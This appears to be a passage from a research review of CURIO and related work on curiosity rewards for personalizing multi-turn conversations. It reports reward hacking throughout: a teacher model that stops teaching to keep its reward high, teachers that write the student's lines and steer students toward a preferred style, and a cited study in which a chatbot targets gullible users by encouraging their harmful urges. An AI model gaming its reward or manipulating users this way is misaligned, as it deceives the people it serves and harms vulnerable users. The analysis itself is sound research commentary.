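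Training did much better. Zhang and colleagues had a stronger language model, with access to the missing information, propose several questions at each point in a conversation. They recorded the simulated user's replies in advance and scored each question on how much new information it brought out immediately and how good the final answer tended to be afterwards. They then trained Qwen to favor the questions that scored above the others at the same point. The trained model asked questions in response to 88.4% of the queries with unclear goals and only 5.2% of the complete ones.

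| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the goal is unclear | Asks when the query is complete | Answer coverage, unclear goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.49 |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 42.8% | 0.52 |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 6.4% | 0.60 |
| Trained with turn-by-turn scores | 88.4% | 5.2% | 0.64 |

Answer coverage measures how well the final answer matches everything the user originally wanted, with 1 as a perfect match. Most of the improvement came from having the model imitate the highest-scoring conversations, and comparing questions turn by turn added a smaller amount.

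The part of the score for immediate information resembles a curiosity reward more than the part based on the final answer does. Removing it lowered coverage from 0.64 to 0.60 for queries with unclear goals, and from 0.67 to 0.66 for those that also lacked details. Removing the part based on the final answer lowered coverage more, to 0.58 and 0.60 respectively. So rewarding information for its own sake helped, but less than rewarding information that led to a good answer. There is little difference between the two in CURIO's exercise task, because the only thing to find out about the user is which plan is correct.

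Like CURIO, the method needs privileged information during training, because the model that proposes the questions is shown what is missing. But the missing information differs from one query to the next, so the trained model can't rely on a fixed list of questions. This makes it a better test of learning to ask in general. Some of the ability carried over to other datasets. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions not used in training, Qwen went from asking about 1.1% of the ambiguous ones to 16.3%, a large relative gain but far below the 88.4% on the benchmark it trained for. Gemma3-27B, trained the same way, reached 34.4%.

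These results also depend on a simulated user who gives a useful answer to every well-aimed question. Zhang and colleagues note that real people give partial answers, change the subject or decline to elaborate, and consider their gains a likely upper bound.

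## The education experiment: adapting to a student's learning style

In the second test of CURIO, the policy model acts as a teacher, and the user is a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on work. The teacher has up to ten turns to explain a topic such as photosynthesis and isn't told which kind of student it has. Lior Shani and colleagues created the original version of this task in 2024, in the same work that supplied CURIO's baseline.

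In the fitness task, each user had one right plan. A lesson has no right answer, so a reward model scores the quality of the finished conversation without taking the student's learning style into account. A student who dislikes the lesson might make the conversation read a little worse, but otherwise a lesson told as a story gets the same score whether or not the student wanted a story. If the teacher model learns to find out what the student prefers, the curiosity reward is probably the reason.

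### Personalization and quality

Wan and colleagues used Gemini, a Google language model, to judge pairs of conversations from two differently trained teachers. Gemini picked the conversation that better suited the student's preference and, in a separate comparison, the better conversation overall. The table shows how often each curiosity reward beat the multi-turn RLHF baseline, so 50% is a draw.

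| Curiosity reward | Wins on personalization | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Acc | 92% | 13% |
| DiffLogAcc | 76% | 54% |
| DiffAcc | 57% | 28% |
| Ent | 50% | 27% |
| DiffEnt | 48% | 35% |
| InfoGain | 7% | 1% |

Of the six rewards Wan and colleagues tried, only DiffLogAcc improved personalization without making the conversations worse. They write in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that CURIO personalizes lessons "while maintaining conversation quality", but this is true only of DiffLogAcc.

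They also call DiffLogAcc significantly better than the baseline on quality, but this is doubtful. The percentages fit 316 comparisons for each pair of models. If that is the number, 54% is only about 1.4 standard errors above 50%, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. The 76% for personalization is more than nine standard errors above 50%, so sampling noise in the comparisons can't explain it.

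Matching the baseline on conversation quality is still a good result for the DiffLogAcc model. Wan pointed out in a post (yanmingwan.bsky.social, 2025) that the baseline was trained to optimize quality using exactly the prompt that the judge later used. The DiffLogAcc model had the same quality reward, and so the same advantage, but it also had to pursue a second goal. One would expect the second goal to reduce conversation quality, but there is no sign that it did.

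The other rankings are less stable. In the April 2025 version of the paper, DiffAcc won 75% of the personalization comparisons and Acc won 63%. In the July version, DiffAcc fell to 57% and Acc rose to 92%. The judge's sampling noise is unlikely to explain changes this large, so something about the training or the evaluation must have caused them. Since the order of these two rewards reversed between versions, a single set of results for DiffLogAcc also deserves some caution.

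The July results also contain a smaller inconsistency. Ent wins 50% of its personalization comparisons with the baseline, but the baseline wins 55.7% of its comparisons with Ent. Unless the judge compared the two models twice, the two percentages should add up to at most 100%.

### The teacher that stopped teaching

The Acc model has the best personalization score but one of the worst quality scores, and a sample lesson on photosynthesis shows why. The model, acting as the teacher, finds out that the student likes stories, then keeps the conversation on stories and stops teaching photosynthesis. Acc rewards it on every turn for the probability that the user model assigns to the student's true type, and more talk about stories keeps that probability high.

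A judge looking only for attention to the student's preference will like this conversation, but one looking for a good lesson won't. Anyone who tracked only personalization during development would have picked Acc as the best of the six by a wide margin.

InfoGain did badly on both measures. A teacher can keep the user model's belief moving without either adapting to the student or teaching well.

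### One lesson for every student

On personalization, Ent and DiffEnt won nearly every comparison when the student preferred hands-on work and none when the student preferred stories. Their average win rates are near 50% because the two kinds of student were about equally common.

So these teachers had learned to treat every student as a hands-on learner, which is the controlling behavior that entropy-based rewards permit. Producing the same signs of certainty every time is presumably easier than finding out what each student wants.

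The DiffEnt teacher also wrote some of the student's lines itself. The user model's input includes the teacher's messages, so an invented reply can make the model more certain about the student even though the student has expressed no preference.

Controlling behavior was not a problem in the fitness experiment, where the user model had the true rules and was hard to mislead. A judgment about a student's preferred learning style, based on a conversation, is much easier to influence. The education experiment is probably the better guide to how an entropy-based reward would behave in most real applications.

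### Steering the user model or the student

A teacher could make the user model confident that a story-lover prefers hands-on work in two ways. It could fill the conversation with hands-on activities until the user model predicts the wrong preference, even though the student still prefers stories. Or it could persuade the student to prefer hands-on work.

Wan and colleagues' paper mostly describes the teacher as misleading the user model. In the Bluesky thread, though, Wan wrote that the model scores well by "convincing the user" to adopt a preference it can satisfy more easily. A later paper, *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes CURIO's simulated student as easily convinced to switch to a learning style that was easier to teach. Abdulhai and Jaques worked on both papers.

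The transcripts fit the first account better. A teacher that writes the student's lines doesn't have to convince the student. The entropy-based rewards also depend only on how certain the user model is, not on which style is easier to teach. Both could still be happening, since a student who has been persuaded will also produce lines that mislead the user model.

According to the thread, baselines also show controlling behavior, which needs a different explanation. The baseline's reward doesn't involve a user model, so misleading one wouldn't increase that reward. If the baseline steers students, it's probably because lessons in one style score higher on quality. But it can't have pushed everyone toward hands-on work as hard as the entropy-based teachers did, or it wouldn't have beaten them every time with students who preferred stories.

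The right fix depends on which account is correct. If the teacher is misleading the user model, a developer could make that harder by letting the model read only the student's own messages. Stopping the teacher from writing the student's turns would be even easier. Neither change would help if the teacher is changing the student's mind. That would also be the more serious problem with real people, because they would come away with a preference that suited the system.

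### What true labels can prevent

Wan and colleagues argue that personalization grounded in the user's true traits is generally safer, and it was in these lessons. The student's true type stays fixed for the whole conversation, so an accuracy-based reward falls if the teacher misleads the user model about that type or persuades the student to act like the other one.

But the protection depends on the formula as well as the labels. Suppose 60% of students prefer hands-on work, and a teacher makes the user model 95% sure that every student does. The average belief in the true type is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, compared with 0.5 for a teacher that leaves the user model undecided. Since DiffAcc's total depends on the final belief in the true type, it rewards steering everyone toward the majority preference more than doing nothing.

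DiffLogAcc uses the logarithm of the belief, which averages −1.23 for the steering teacher and −0.69 for the undecided one, so steering scores lower. Finding out each student's real preference scores higher than both under either reward. If the types are equally common, steering every student scores the same as staying undecided under DiffAcc, but still scores lower under DiffLogAcc. This may be part of the reason DiffLogAcc did better in the lessons, even though both rewards used the same true labels.

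Labels don't stop a teacher from exaggerating a preference either. A student who mildly prefers stories becomes easier to identify if the teacher encourages them to insist on stories alone. Acc's padding is another failure that occurred despite the true labels. A label for learning style also doesn't protect the student's other traits, such as confidence or dependence on the teacher.

Accurate knowledge of a user can make it possible for a chatbot to harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent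 on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging the urge.

Even when only 2% of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the behavior, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harm. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations helped more in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

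The model in that experiment correctly identified which users were gullible. A curiosity reward with true labels would have rewarded it for identifying them sooner, regardless of how it used that information. CURIO's teacher is safer in this respect because a separate reward model scores the lesson, and the student's approval isn't the goal. A commercial tutor trained on student ratings wouldn't have that safeguard.

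### A student who agrees too easily

The simulated student is a weak point in the experiment, whichever account of the steering is right. In the sample lessons, it tends to go along with whatever the teacher suggests. A real student with no interest in an activity might complain or give one-word answers, which would show the teacher that the activity was a poor fit and make the conversation worse. A student who welcomes everything gives no such feedback, so the teacher loses little by giving a mismatched lesson.

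Abdulhai and colleagues measured how well language models stay in character as students. They gave each simulated student one of 27 learning styles and had another model judge whether each line fitted the assigned character. Only 51% of lines from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did, compared with 82% from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. CURIO also uses Gemma models, though not necessarily the same version.

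Yet about 93% of the Gemma student's lines were consistent with everything it had said before. We would expect this if the student dropped its assigned learning style early, perhaps to fit in with the teacher, and then kept to the new one. A developer who checked only for contradictions within a conversation would miss that change.

They then reversed the usual arrangement by training the student, rewarding it for each line that fitted its character. In the education task, this raised the Llama student's consistency score by about 21%. The teacher stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher trained with a more consistent student would stop steering it. A more consistent student should at least be harder to persuade, but that wouldn't stop a teacher like DiffEnt's from claiming the student had said things it hadn't.

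Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't quite the same as realism. People change their minds for good reasons. For example, a student who expected to hate experiments but enjoyed one would lose points for consistency by saying so.

An inaccurate simulated user matters more in a longer conversation, because an unrealistic reply on the first turn affects all the later ones. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put a limit on the damage:

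|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) · δ(i), with i running from 0 to H − 1

Here J_real and J_sim are a policy's expected total rewards with real and simulated users, H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest possible reward on any turn, and δ(i) measures how far the simulated user's replies on turn i differ from a real user's. If δ is the same on every turn, the limit is 21 · R_max · δ for a six-turn conversation and 55 · R_max · δ for a ten-turn one. These are worst cases, and the real gap could be far smaller, but they suggest that an error in the simulated user could do more damage in CURIO's lessons than in its fitness conversations.

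Wang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to help users edit documents, and whether training helped depended on the simulated user. They scored the edited text by its overlap with a target version. The score was 32.2 before training. Training with a simulated user that was only instructed to act like one lowered it to 26.1, while training with a simulated user that had learned from example dialogues raised it to 34.6. They attribute the drop to the model learning to exploit simulated users that accept bad work or give away the answer.

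In a math-tutoring task, the better simulated user raised accuracy only from 89.3% to 91.5%, which is within the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues describe their simulated user as aligned with human behavior, but they trained it on dialogues in which a larger language model played the user. Their results are good evidence that an overly agreeable simulated user can ruin training, but they don't show that the replacement behaves like a person.

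### Preferring a style and learning from it

CURIO's education experiment doesn't measure learning. The judge's prompt for conversation quality doesn't cover whether the student understood the lesson. This would be hard to assess anyway, because a language model playing a student could very likely explain how photosynthesis works before the lesson begins.

Learning styles are also a problematic choice of what to personalize. Students do have preferences about how they are taught, but many psychologists doubt that matching lessons to those preferences improves learning. Matching would be worthwhile only if students who like stories learned more from stories and students who like hands-on work learned more from hands-on work. If both groups learned photosynthesis better by doing an experiment, the best teacher would give everyone the experiment. The DiffEnt teacher, which treats everyone as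 a hands-on student, would then be teaching that topic well even though it failed to personalize.

To test whether the adaptation helps students learn, researchers could randomly assign real students to the DiffLogAcc teacher or the baseline, then give them all the same test on the topic a week later. A third group could get DiffLogAcc lessons in the style they didn't prefer. If that group scored as well as the first DiffLogAcc group, the adaptation wasn't helping, even if students liked the matched lessons better.

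CURIO could also work with a hidden user type other than learning style, such as a misconception that plants get most of their mass from the soil. The curiosity reward would then favor questions that reveal what the student has misunderstood. It is much clearer why knowing a student's misconception would improve teaching than why knowing their learning style would. Such a student would be harder to simulate, though, because a model that can already give the right answer would have to keep giving the wrong one until the teacher had explained it properly.
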